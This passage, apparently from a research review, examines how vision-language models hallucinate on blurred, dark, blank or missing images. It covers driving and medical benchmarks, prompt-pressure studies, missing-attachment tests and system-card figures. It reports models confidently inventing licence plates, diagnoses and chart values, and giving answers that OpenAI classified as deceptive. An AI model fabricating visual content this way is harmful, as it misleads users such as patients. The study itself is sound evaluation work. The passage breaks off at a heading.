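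Cases where the answer stays the same but the explanation changes are more informative. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked what some cows were eating. It answered "hay" at every level of blur, though the correct answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanation shifted from claims about the picture to the general fact that cows eat hay.

Damage can also leave accuracy almost unchanged, which is not necessarily a sign of robustness. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench, a set of driving questions with 15 kinds of image damage, including darkness, fog, motion blur, water on the lens and failed cameras. They tested twelve models on clean, damaged and completely black images. (They call the black condition "text-only", but the models did receive an image file, so this report treats it as a blank image.) Damage made human participants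 much less accurate, while most models' accuracy barely changed. On questions about what the car itself would do next, the human score fell from 69.5 to 54.1. GPT-4o's score fell from 45.4 to 44.3, and it scored 50.0 on black images.

The models differed more from one another on black frames. The table shows their accuracy on three-option questions about how a nearby object was moving, where random guessing would get about 33%. People scored 93.3% on the clean pictures.

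| Model | Clean picture | Black frame |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The first four models apparently got little from the pictures even when they were clear. They could guess from the questions, since each one names the camera and the object's position in the frame, and a car on the left of the front view is more likely to be doing some things than others. In the source dataset, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own behaviour. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but that doesn't remove the clues in the wording.

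On open-ended questions, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its clean-image score when the frame was black. GPT-3.5 graded these answers using a rubric that also rewarded coherent explanations, and general driving advice, such as keeping a safe distance, is hard to mark as wrong. These models are all several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Comparing scores on clean and damaged images is still a flawed test of robustness, because a model that ignores the images will appear perfectly robust.

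### Invented objects and missed ones

Cheng and Li are among the few to count inventions and omissions separately. They took street scenes from Cityscapes, a driving dataset with every object labelled, and damaged each one in three ways at three strengths. The motion blur was 7, 15 or 25 pixels long, the darkening used powers of 1.6, 2.2 and 3.0, and a rectangle covered about 8%, 15% or 25% of the picture. They asked Qwen2-VL to describe each scene. The invention rate is the average share of object types named in a picture's description that are not in the scene. The omission rate is the share of pictures whose description leaves out at least one safety-relevant object type, such as pedestrians or traffic signs.

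| Condition | Invention rate (mild, medium, severe) | Omission rate (mild, medium, severe) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Low light | 0.10, 0.11, 0.15 | 0.74, 0.62, 0.70 |
| Motion blur | 0.12, 0.20, 0.17 | 0.68, 0.76, 0.86 |
| Obstruction | 0.08, 0.07, 0.09 | 0.74, 0.84, 0.78 |

Object hallucination peaked at medium blur and fell at stronger blur, while omissions kept rising. Darkening the image increased hallucination only at the strongest setting, and covering part of the scene reduced it. Two other models, CLIP and SigLIP, which pick objects from a list instead of writing a description, also hallucinated more under blur and less under obstruction. These effects may differ because a blurred patch still has a shape that can be mistaken for a cyclist, whereas a black rectangle doesn't resemble anything on a street.

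Qwen2-VL's omission rates are all multiples of 0.02, which would fit 50 pictures per condition, so a difference of two or three hundredths may be due to chance. Damaging a picture can also change which objects a model invents. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) reports that most of the objects LLaVA-1.5 invented under heavy noise were ones it had not invented from the clear picture.

On yes-or-no questions, a model invents an object only when it wrongly answers "yes". A model that shifts towards "no" as images get worse loses accuracy without inventing anything. On RePOPE, about half of the answers stayed the same through all the blurring and accuracy ended near half, which is what would happen if a model gave the same answer to nearly every question. The reported accuracy doesn't show whether that answer would be "yes" or "no".

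*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) masked objects in photographs and asked models whether they were there, and the models often answered "yes". The surroundings were still visible, and a table with place settings makes a hidden chair likely. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, found the opposite when they tested MedGemma, a medical model, on yes-or-no questions about radiology images. At the level of noise where its performance broke down, every wrong answer was a "no" that should have been "yes", as were 24 of the 25 wrong answers under blur.

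The researchers then reversed the order of the answer options and reran 120 undamaged images. MedGemma had answered "no" to 65.8% of them with the original order, but it answered "yes" to 77.5% with the reversed order. Most of its apparent preference for "no" therefore came from the order of the options. Until more studies vary this order, the evidence does not support a general claim that poor images make models more likely to answer "yes" or "no".

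### Admissions that the picture is unclear

DriveBench includes a test of whether models acknowledge damage to the image. Xie and colleagues mentioned the type of damage in the question, for example by asking for the important objects "in the snowy day", and accuracy fell for most models. On dark pictures, GPT-4o lost 13 percentage points and LLaVA-NeXT nearly 21. Accuracy fell partly because models began to reply that they could not determine an object's movement due to, for example, the camera crash, and the benchmark counted those replies as errors. When the question did not mention the damage, the models seldom brought it up.

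This does not show that the models had noticed the damage, because a prompt that names the fault also gives them the excuse. In a more informative test, which asked directly what was wrong with a picture, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 identified the weather effect 69.7% of the time and the type of motion blur 71.3% of the time, but transmission errors only 10.2% of the time. This ability evidently had little influence on its other answers. Naming the damage in a driving question changed its accuracy on dark pictures by only about one point, and it kept answering "going ahead" whatever the frame showed.

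Kim and Moon found a similar gap in newer models. They showed each model three example questions with pictures at a given level of damage and asked how many of 100 such questions it would get right. Of 25 open models, 24 predicted lower accuracy under blur, and 23 predicted too large a drop, often to zero. Their actual accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to the level of guessing. A forecast of zero would make sense for a model that declined to answer, but these models answered and got some questions right by chance. The forecasts of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were much more accurate, though still slightly worse than assuming the average drop of the open models.

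Scoring rules can hide a model's admissions of uncertainty. Cheng and Li asked models whether it was safe to drive forward and counted every non-committal reply as a failure. Qwen2-VL gave a usable yes or no for only 4% of the undamaged scenes and 22% of the most heavily obstructed ones, so its failure rate was close to 100% everywhere and is almost no use for measuring the effect of the damage. Cheng and Li also show an unnamed GPT-family model's replies to versions of one scene. It answered "uncertain" only when a black rectangle covered the middle of the view. It responded appropriately to the darkest version, correctly reporting cyclists, pedestrians and a red light and adding that visibility was low.

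Hao and Floresca included an option to abstain in every question and instructed the models to choose it when they could not answer with confidence. They increased noise or blur over 13 levels and made the image completely black at the 14th. They followed only the cases that a model had answered correctly and confidently on the clear image. Only MedGemma, one of three models, had enough of these cases. Ovis, a general-purpose model, wrongly abstained on every clear retinal photograph.

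The researchers defined the breaking point as the first level at which the share of cases the model answered both confidently and correctly was no higher than giving the same answer every time could achieve. The table shows the share of all cases in which MedGemma still answered at that level, and the share in which it answered wrongly.

| Images | Damage | Still answered | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
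| Retinal photographs | Noise | 64.8% | 37.9% |
| Retinal photographs | Blur | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Skin lesions | Noise | 100% | 63.6% |
| Skin lesions | Blur | 100% | 65.0% |
| Radiology (yes or no) | Noise | 84.4% | 17.2% |
| Radiology (yes or no) | Blur | 86.7% | 19.5% |

Hao and Floresca call the third column a mirage rate. The label is too harsh, since the images still contain some evidence at the breaking point and most of the radiology answers were right. The skin-lesion result is worrying, though, because MedGemma got almost two-thirds of the cases wrong and abstained on none.

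The good result for blurred retinal photographs is fragile. At the black level, MedGemma abstained on all 256 photographs when the abstain option came last in the list, but on none when it came first or in the middle. An abstention rate from a single ordering of the options may therefore reflect the position of the abstain option as much as any response to the image.

The model's own uncertainty was not a reliable warning either. Beyond the breaking point, its probability distribution still showed low uncertainty for 78.5% of its wrong answers about blurred skin lesions. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale, across 40 models, seven types of medical imaging and 18 kinds of damage. As the damage grew, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the models became more overconfident. Hao and Floresca point out that this benchmark estimates confidence from how well repeated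 answers agree. A model that falls back on one default answer would give the same answer every time, so the measure may partly reflect that habit rather than confidence.

### Insistent questions about illegible details

The Ghost-100 studies turn the design around. The picture stays the same, with the requested detail illegible or missing from the start, and the pressure in the prompt rises by degrees. In the first study, from January 2026, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, used an image generator to make 600 pictures in six categories, such as name badges with unreadable text and clocks without hands. Any specific name or time is therefore an invention. For a badge, the five prompts run as follows:

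1. A yes-or-no question about whether the name is clearly visible.
2. A polite request to attempt a transcription.
3. An instruction to transcribe the name accurately.
4. A statement that the model is required to provide the transcription.
5. An order to provide the name immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

Human annotators judged which replies from three open models contained an invention. In all three models, the share of replies with an invention rose sharply from level 1 to level 2. It later dipped from level 2 to 3 in Qwen3-VL-8B, from level 3 to 4 in Qwen2-VL-7B, and at level 5 in MiniCPM-V 2.6.

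For one image of a clock, the model correctly said at level 1 that the time was not clearly visible, and at level 2 it explained that the angle and focus made the clock hard to read. At level 3 it guessed about 10:10 and described where the hands were. At level 4 it repeated 10:10 and remarked that clock advertisements often use this time because it looks symmetrical. At level 5 it answered about 9:07.

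The change in the question explains the first jump more simply than tone does. At level 1 the model is asked whether the name is visible, while at level 2 it is asked for the name, and the word "attempt" encourages a guess. The dips also need careful interpretation, because the annotators counted any refusal as free of invention. In one published example, the model refused the level 5 order to give the name, citing privacy. It invented nothing, but its reply implies that the name is readable, so the user still doesn't learn that the badge is illegible.

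In April, the group published a larger version, *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026). They kept the six categories and added two with missing objects, such as a speaker at a podium with no microphone. They tested nine open models on the 800 pictures and replaced the human annotators with fixed rules. GPT-4o-mini separately scored the severity of each hallucination from 1 to 5, without access to the pictures.

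| Model | Average invention rate | Change as pressure rose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.05% | 1.50% at level 1, 13.50% at level 3, 0.12% at level 5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.40% | Flat, between 14.12% and 14.62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.00% | From 21.38% at level 1 to 37.62% at level 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.22% | From 23.12% to 41.75% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.95% | Jumped at level 3, then fell slightly |
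| InternVL3-8B | 35.43% | Fell at first, rose at level 4, eased at level 5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 41.08% | Severity dipped midway, then rose |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 47.80% | Severity fell at level 2, then rose |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 52.18% | From 38.62% to 63.75% |

The averages are not fully reliable, so the rates at single levels are a safer guide. The text of the April paper gives averages of 3.42% for InternVL2.5 and 61.80% for DeepSeek-VL, but its table gives 14.40% and 52.18%. Gemma-4's average must be too low, because its three published rates would give an average of 3.02% across all five levels even if the other two were zero.

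The two studies differ on the effect of pressure mostly in their summaries. The introduction to the January paper states that more demanding tones consistently lowered invention, but its results show no such consistent drop. A caption in the April paper states that pressure "consistently" raised invention in susceptible models, while the results section describes the rise as general and "not perfectly monotonic". In both sets of results, invention often rises with pressure, with reversals that depend on the model. Only Qwen3-VL-8B was tested in both studies. Its invention rate dipped at level 3 in the January paper, which is compatible with the April paper's finding of a higher rate at level 5 than at level 1.

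Changes to the design could also matter. In the new missing-object categories, the level 4 prompt tells the model to "err on the side of PRESENT" when uncertain, and level 5 requires the same unless the model is completely sure that the object is absent. If a model follows these instructions and answers that the missing object is present, the scoring counts its answer as an invention. The January paper also prints a level 5 prompt that asks for "the name on the clock or watch", which the April version corrects to "the time". If the experiment used the January wording, the strongest prompt made little sense for the clock pictures.

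Some of the pictures may also be flawed. In an automatic audit, 717 of the 800 pictures met the design rules, with the lowest pass rates for digital displays (79%) and for scenes in which a person's actions imply an object (78%). The main results include all 800. In a published example about missing earbuds, the model reported an earbud in a woman's ear at every level and may have been correct.

The type of question made a large difference. At the highest pressure, most models invented a time for nearly every unreadable clock, but several almost never claimed that a missing object was present. Asking for a value appears to be riskier than asking whether something is there, and the safest question in either study was whether the detail was visible. Users can apply that finding directly. However, the models tested were open and of moderate size, and the effect may be smaller in the leading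 commercial ones.

### Artificial damage and real bad photographs

These experiments all began with good pictures, in which the photographer had pointed the camera at the subject and held it reasonably steady, and whoever wrote the question could see the answer. Real failures often begin when the photographer aims the camera. A person who cannot see the viewfinder may photograph the back of a packet or cut off half the label, and adding blur to a well-framed picture does not reproduce that.

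Faults in real photographs also occur together. A photograph taken in dim light is noisy as well as dark, and it is often blurred because the shutter stays open longer. The phone's software then smooths the noise and sharpens the image, which can create crisp edges that were never in the scene. Cheng and Li applied each kind of damage separately, as most studies do, so their results can't show whether blur and darkness together cause more hallucination than the sum of their separate effects. Hao and Floresca warn that synthetic noise and blur may not resemble the faults in real clinical images.

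Artificial damage may also be too similar to what a model saw in training. Developers often add noise, compression and colour changes to training pictures to make a model more robust, as Zhou and colleagues did when they fine-tuned one of their models. A model could learn to handle Gaussian blur added by software and still fail on a photo taken through a greasy lens.

When researchers degrade an image artificially, they can check a model's answers against the undamaged original, although this method also credits lucky guesses, as CHAIR does. A photograph that was already blurry or dark when taken often has no clear version to check against, so people have to judge whether the image supports any answer. They may disagree, particularly when one person can read a half-legible word and another can't.

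## Tests with a blank image or no image at all

If a request comes without an image, any visual detail in the reply is invented, even if it happens to match the picture the user meant to send. Graders don't have to judge how much of the picture is legible, as they do when it is blurry or dark.

The surrounding software can detect a missing file, but a blank image arrives as an ordinary file, so the software would have to inspect the pixels to find the problem. The two main tests of commercial models, one by Asadi and colleagues and one by OpenAI, both omit the image, so the rates they report may not hold for black or white frames.

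### Confident descriptions of missing images

Phantom-0, the test that Asadi and colleagues published in March 2026, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and licence plates. Each question refers to an image that is not provided, for example "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent the questions to versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 through developer interfaces (APIs), with no further instructions. They added "Answer based on the image." to questions that could also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon.

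On average across the categories, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Asked for a licence plate number, Gemini 3 Pro gave BYR 3342 and added that the plate was from Texas. Asked to estimate the size of a crowd, its answer was exactly ninety-eight people. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a missing microscope slide as kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, and both listed structures to support their answers. Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of the same missing newspaper as Spanish under one setting and Chinese under another. In cases like these, the question can't have given away the answer. Newer models were not reliably better, and some had higher rates than their predecessors.

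The rates rose when the researchers added a common type of evaluation instruction, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most models then gave a mirage 90–100% of the time. The instruction is meant to keep answers based on the image, but it also implies that there is one. Stating "Number of attachments: 1" before the question also raised the rates sharply. That statement is false, so the prompt is partly responsible for the mirages, although a good reply would still report that no image had arrived.

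Asadi and colleagues noticed that the same companies' chat apps reported missing images more often than the APIs did. They suspect the apps have extra safeguards, and found that mentioning an attachment seemed to disable them. They give no separate rates for the apps without that mention, so the 60% figure applies most directly to programs that call a model through an API. A lost image is also easiest to overlook in those programs, because one may drop the file and another may pass on the invented description before anyone reads it.

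The scoring can make the mirage rates too low or too high. GPT-5 judged each reply without seeing the question and counted it as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. "This is probably a red-shouldered hawk" could therefore escape being counted, even though the hawk is invented, while a refusal to interpret medical scans on safety grounds could be counted if it didn't mention that the scan was missing. Each category has only ten questions, so a single reply changes its rate by ten percentage points.

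### Invented diagnoses

In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image of "my" skin mole, electrocardiogram, brain MRI, chest X-ray or pathology slide and give a final diagnosis, but they attached no image. They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and no diagnosis were both among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The invented diagnoses often included melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment.

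Every request began with the false statement that one image was attached. The experiment therefore shows which diagnoses the model invents, but it cannot reliably show how often the model would overlook a failed upload. It also covers only one model. We should expect some bias towards disease, since doctors usually order pathology slides because they suspect something, and people who ask for a diagnosis of a mole are often worried about it. Asadi and colleagues did not compare the invented diagnoses with those that real images of these kinds lead to, so the size of any bias is unknown.

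The errors don't always suggest disease. GPT-5 answered a Phantom-0 question about a chest X-ray with a complete report, which concluded that there was no acute abnormality. If a patient's upload failed, false reassurance could be as harmful as a false alarm.

### Benchmark scores without the pictures

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard benchmarks, two of which use video, and tested four models. They define a model's mirage score as its accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

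These scores are better evidence about the benchmarks than about whether a model would abstain when allowed to. The prompts still referred to the provided image, and the multiple-choice ones required the model to select exactly one answer, so reporting that the image was missing would have gone against the instructions.

The score also isn't corrected for lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that gets 75% of such questions right with the images would keep two-thirds of that accuracy by guessing at random without them. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off solved 2 of 85 visual puzzles without the images and did no better with them. Its mirage score would be 100%, even though the text was almost useless.

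Asadi and colleagues report three models' accuracy without the images on three of the benchmarks. Each cell below shows accuracy with the images, accuracy without them, and the share of the original accuracy that remained.

| Model | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MicroVQA (microscopy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0%, 47.9% (63% kept) | 65.5%, 43.9% (67%) | 61.5%, 43.8% (71%) |
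| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0%, 49.6% (73%) | 65.9%, 49.2% (75%) | 63.5%, 44.9% (71%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0%, 44.6% (55%) | 77.8%, 37.9% (49%) | 68.8%, 32.1% (47%) |

Random guessing would score 25% on this version of MMMU-Pro and 20% on the other two, so the text clearly helps. MMMU-Pro's designers had already tried to filter out questions that a text-only model could solve. The counts don't support one of the paper's main claims, that every model scored more without the images than it gained from them. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without the images and gained 39.9 points from them, and its gain on MicroVQA was also larger than its score without images. The claim may rest on a different run. In these figures, the model with the best scores when it had the images also had the worst scores without them.

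Some of the accuracy that remains without images comes from patterns in the tests. Gemini 3 Pro, given no images, scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about those question sets in training.

To test how far such patterns could go, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The model never received an X-ray. On the held-out test, it outscored all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. But it had been trained on 100,000 questions written in the same way, which presumably none of the radiologists had. The result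 shows that a model can outscore radiologists on this test by using patterns in the questions, so a hospital should not take a high score as evidence that a model can interpret a scan.

#### Telling the model to guess

The researchers also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. Across 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, it did better without this notice in 23, better with it in 5 and equally well in 2. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes, reasoning cautiously from the question when told that the image is missing, and otherwise constructing a likely picture and drawing on associations that the cautious mode doesn't use.

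That explanation fits the theory that a model fills in the image it expects, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The added instruction told the model that the image was missing, but it also asked for a guess and a written reason, and a model may answer less carefully when asked to guess. A better control would state that the image was missing and otherwise ask for the same careful answer. The finding matters to benchmark builders, who often use a "guess without the image" prompt to find questions that can be answered without one. With GPT-5.1, that method would have missed some of those questions.

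Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, B-Clean, which drops every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed 74–77% of the questions in the three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two of them. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

The filter causes part of this. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, so many questions could have been dropped because of lucky guesses. The filter also leaves only questions that every model answered wrongly without the image. A model that repeats those answers when given the image scores zero, which is how GPT-5.1 could fall below the 20% expected from chance. The cleaned scores are useful for comparing these three models, as Asadi and colleagues intend, but they underestimate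 the models' visual ability.

### OpenAI's test with missing charts

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), earlier models would invent answers when a user asked about an image that was not available. OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were requests from which OpenAI had removed important content. Others involved broken tools or coding tasks with an obstacle that the model could not overcome.

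To test the result of the training, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. In August 2025 it classified 9% of the GPT-5 reasoning model's responses as deceptive, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable and poorly specified questions, where the model recognised 53% of the cases in which it should abstain and o3 recognised 44%. The training seems to have helped most on tests that resembled it.

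OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, splits the chart test by how strictly the prompt controls the answer's format.

| Model (reasoning version) | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI explains that some prompts contained instructions such as "Only output an integer", and that GPT-5.2 followed them instead of abstaining. A model that obeys such an instruction can't say that the chart is missing. A program that expects a number might not be able to handle a sentence, but an invented number is still worse than an error message because the program will treat it as data.

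The explanation accounts for only part of the failure, as OpenAI acknowledges. GPT-5.2 answered about 35 percentage points more often under strict rules than under lenient ones, but even under lenient rules it answered 20 points more often than GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 answered at nearly the same rate under both sets of rules, so a strict format does not force a model to invent an answer.

The December document also does not explain why GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of the time when the original GPT-5 had scored 9%. The model may have become worse, or the test may have changed. OpenAI described the measure in August as the share of deceptive responses and in December as whether the model attempts an answer. The two measures could give different results if, for example, a model gives a number but labels it a guess.

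Over the same period, OpenAI's estimate of deception in real traffic fell from 7.7% of responses for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. The two trends are compatible because the traffic estimate covers many kinds of behaviour, including invented citations and false reports about tools. If few requests are missing an image, failures on those requests would barely affect the estimate.

### Why GPT-5 does well on one test and badly on the other

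GPT-5 is among the models with high mirage rates on Phantom-0, but it nearly always passed OpenAI's chart test, which differs from Phantom-0 in several ways.

| | Phantom-0 | OpenAI's August 2025 chart test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories | Questions about scientific charts |
| Prompt | The question alone, sometimes with "Answer based on the image" | Benchmark prompts, at least some of which probably restricted the form of the answer |
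| Version of GPT-5 | API versions, including one with reasoning switched off | The reasoning model |
| Failure | The reply mentions neither a missing image nor any uncertainty | The grader classifies the reply as deceptive |

Training is probably the main reason, because OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that an input was missing and then tested it on requests with a missing input. The system card doesn't state whether the training examples included charts. Chart questions alone don't make a model abstain, since o3 failed on 87% of them. Phantom-0 covers bird photographs, paintings and handwritten notes, where the training may have had less effect.

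The version of the model may also matter. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, which gives it a chance to detect that there is no chart. With reasoning switched off, the answer begins immediately. But o3 is also a reasoning model, so reasoning is not enough without the right training.

The difference in prompts should, if anything, have helped GPT-5 on Phantom-0, because a model can easily answer a bare question with "no image is attached", while a demand for a single number discourages that reply. The Phantom-0 judge was also lenient in one respect, since any reply that expressed uncertainty passed. Neither difference is likely to explain GPT-5's worse result on Phantom-0, unless many of its replies were refusals that didn't mention the image. Running one fixed version of GPT-5 on both sets of questions, with the same judge, would resolve most of the uncertainty.

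### Figures for newer models

OpenAI's later *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) is less informative on this point. It reports checks for deceptive behaviour on prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, but its safety evaluations don't include a missing-image rate. In health conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for additional context much less often than GPT-5.2 and performed worse when information might be missing. These conversations didn't test images, but the results give no reason to assume that the problem had gone away.

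Anthropic's closest equivalent tests what it calls input hallucinations. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts that refer to a missing attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder. Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content on 93.8% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 91.8%. Mythos Preview's 6.2% failure rate cannot be compared directly with GPT-5.2's 54%, because Anthropic and OpenAI used different prompts and Anthropic's missing attachments could be documents as well as photographs.

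Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model is less likely than earlier ones to hallucinate inputs. This finding comes from an automated audit in which another model scored about 4,100 simulated sessions per model. Anthropic cautions that such scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The card lists no separate test with missing images.

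No missing-image rate had been found by early December 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. OpenAI's last known figure is a year old and predates several releases. Rates fell from 87% to 9% and then rose to 54% or more within a few months of 2025, so older results are a poor guide to how current models behave.

### When blank and absent images give different results

A model that reports that an image is missing may still invent content for a blank one. Further training can also affect one kind of bad input more than another. Ahmed and colleagues' method eliminated mirages on blank images but left some on unrelated images.

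An informal test from June 2026 involved image generation rather than description. People had reported online that ChatGPT produced disturbing pictures when they asked it to restore an attached photograph without attaching one. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, tried the request on both chatbots. ChatGPT replied that no image was attached, and repeated this when told that there was one, but it generated strange scenes when given a blank white file. Gemini returned the white file unchanged but invented pictures when there was no attachment.

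The prompt included the instruction "No questions, no explanatory text, just the restored image", which, like OpenAI's "Only output an integer", left little room for an objection. A few attempts by one reporter can't establish a failure rate for either product, and other users had seen ChatGPT fail when the image was missing, a case it handled correctly here. But the attempts show that each chatbot could handle one kind of empty input and fail on the other, so testing only with missing attachments doesn't show how a chatbot will respond to an all-black photograph.

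## How errors on unclear images differ from errors on clear ones

A clear photograph contains the evidence a model needs. If the model still names an absent object, it has misread that evidence or its learned expectations have overridden the evidence, and a better model could answer correctly from the same pixels. For example, PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, answers "yes" when asked whether it can see a leopard in certain photographs of beads. No model can tell from a completely black image whether a leopard was in front of the camera, so "yes" and "no" would both be guesses. The only correct response is to say that the image is black.

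### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what a model has learned, so better training or a better design can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input and remains even for a perfect model, so reducing it requires a better photograph.

A step in the proof of Ahmed and colleagues' Proposition 1 separates the two, although they use it for another purpose. Let $p$ be the true probabilities of the answers, given the question and the image, and let $r$ be the probabilities that the model assigns. The model's average loss is then

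$$\mathbb{E}_{A \sim p}[-\log r(A)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and grows as they move away from them. A better model could avoid this part of the loss. The two terms correspond roughly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The table applies the formula to the keyboard example, with made-up probabilities for the model.

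| Picture | True probability of a keyboard | Model's probability | Unavoidable loss (nats) | Avoidable loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, bare desk | 4% | 66% | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Blurred desk | 66% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Black frame | 70% | 70% | 0.61 | 0 |

For the black frame there is no avoidable loss, so learning more about desks would not stop the model from producing a mirage.

Real photographs are harder to sort, because one model may be able to read a picture that another cannot. *LanP* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 photographs in which the object is blurred, obscured by rain or darkness, partly hidden or very small. Each picture has one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, and a model scores only if it gets both right, so random guessing would score 25%. On the 50 blurred pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 58%, GPT-4o 94% and InternVL2.5-4B 96%.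 LLaVA-1.5 therefore got at least 19 pictures wrong that InternVL2.5 got right. LLaVA-1.5's uncertainty about those 19 was epistemic, even though the pictures were blurred.

One example is a moving train, which is easier to recognise when the platform and tracks are visible. Wu and colleagues argue that language priors help, because a model has to know what usually stands at a platform. However, their test doesn't separate the effect of such knowledge from that of a sharper encoder, and the 26-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5 scored 86% on the blurred pictures, lower than the 4-billion-parameter version.

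The two kinds of uncertainty can also overlap within one system. Suppose an encoder shrinks a photograph until a medicine label is illegible. The language model can't recover the text, so it should reply that it can't read the label. But the label was legible in the original file, so the developer should raise the resolution as well as train the model to decline.

A blur experiment by Ahmed and colleagues shows how hard it is to decide when a model should stop answering. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline when an image was blank or unrelated to the question, then gave it valid images with increasing blur. It declined 22% of the time without blur and 75% at the strongest blur, while the original model went from 10% to 27%. At the strongest blur, the original model still answered 23% of the questions correctly and the trained one 15%. Some of the lost correct answers may have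 been lucky guesses, and others may have relied on details that were still visible. The researchers did not score abstentions on these images as right or wrong, which would have required someone to judge whether each image still supported an answer.

### Systematic errors on real photographs

Standard tests such as POPE cover few object types and use a limited set of pictures. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, instead searched billions of web images for photographs that make a model report an absent object. They covered 380 object classes and asked "Can you see a … in this image?", with an instruction to answer only yes or no. For each object, the search has four steps:

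1. A text-only model, Llama 3.1-70B, writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might fool a vision-language model, without mentioning the object. In a second version of the method, an image generator draws these scenes and adjusts each drawing to fool the particular model under test.
2. Each description or drawing serves as a search query and retrieves 20 real photographs.
3. An object detector examines them, and the program discards any photograph in which the detector finds even weak signs of the object. It keeps the rest only if the vision-language model answers "yes".
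4. The program retrieves 50 similar photographs for each one it has kept, repeats the checks and groups the successes into clusters.

The generator in the second version minimises

$$-\log p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{yes} \mid x) - \log\bigl(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{object} \mid x)\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the drawing. The first term falls as the vision-language model becomes more likely to say "yes". The second rises if the detector finds the object, which stops the generator from simply drawing it.

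The six searches, which used two methods on each of three models, found a total of over 19,000 clusters and about 950,000 images, though some images may be counted more than once. To check the detector, the researchers looked at ten images per object from one of the searches. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous, such as a close-up of a flat surface that might or might not be a dessert table. The remaining 87% were real errors. In the same check of PaliGemma's 137 apparent false reports on POPE, the object was present in 25.5%.

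#### Causes

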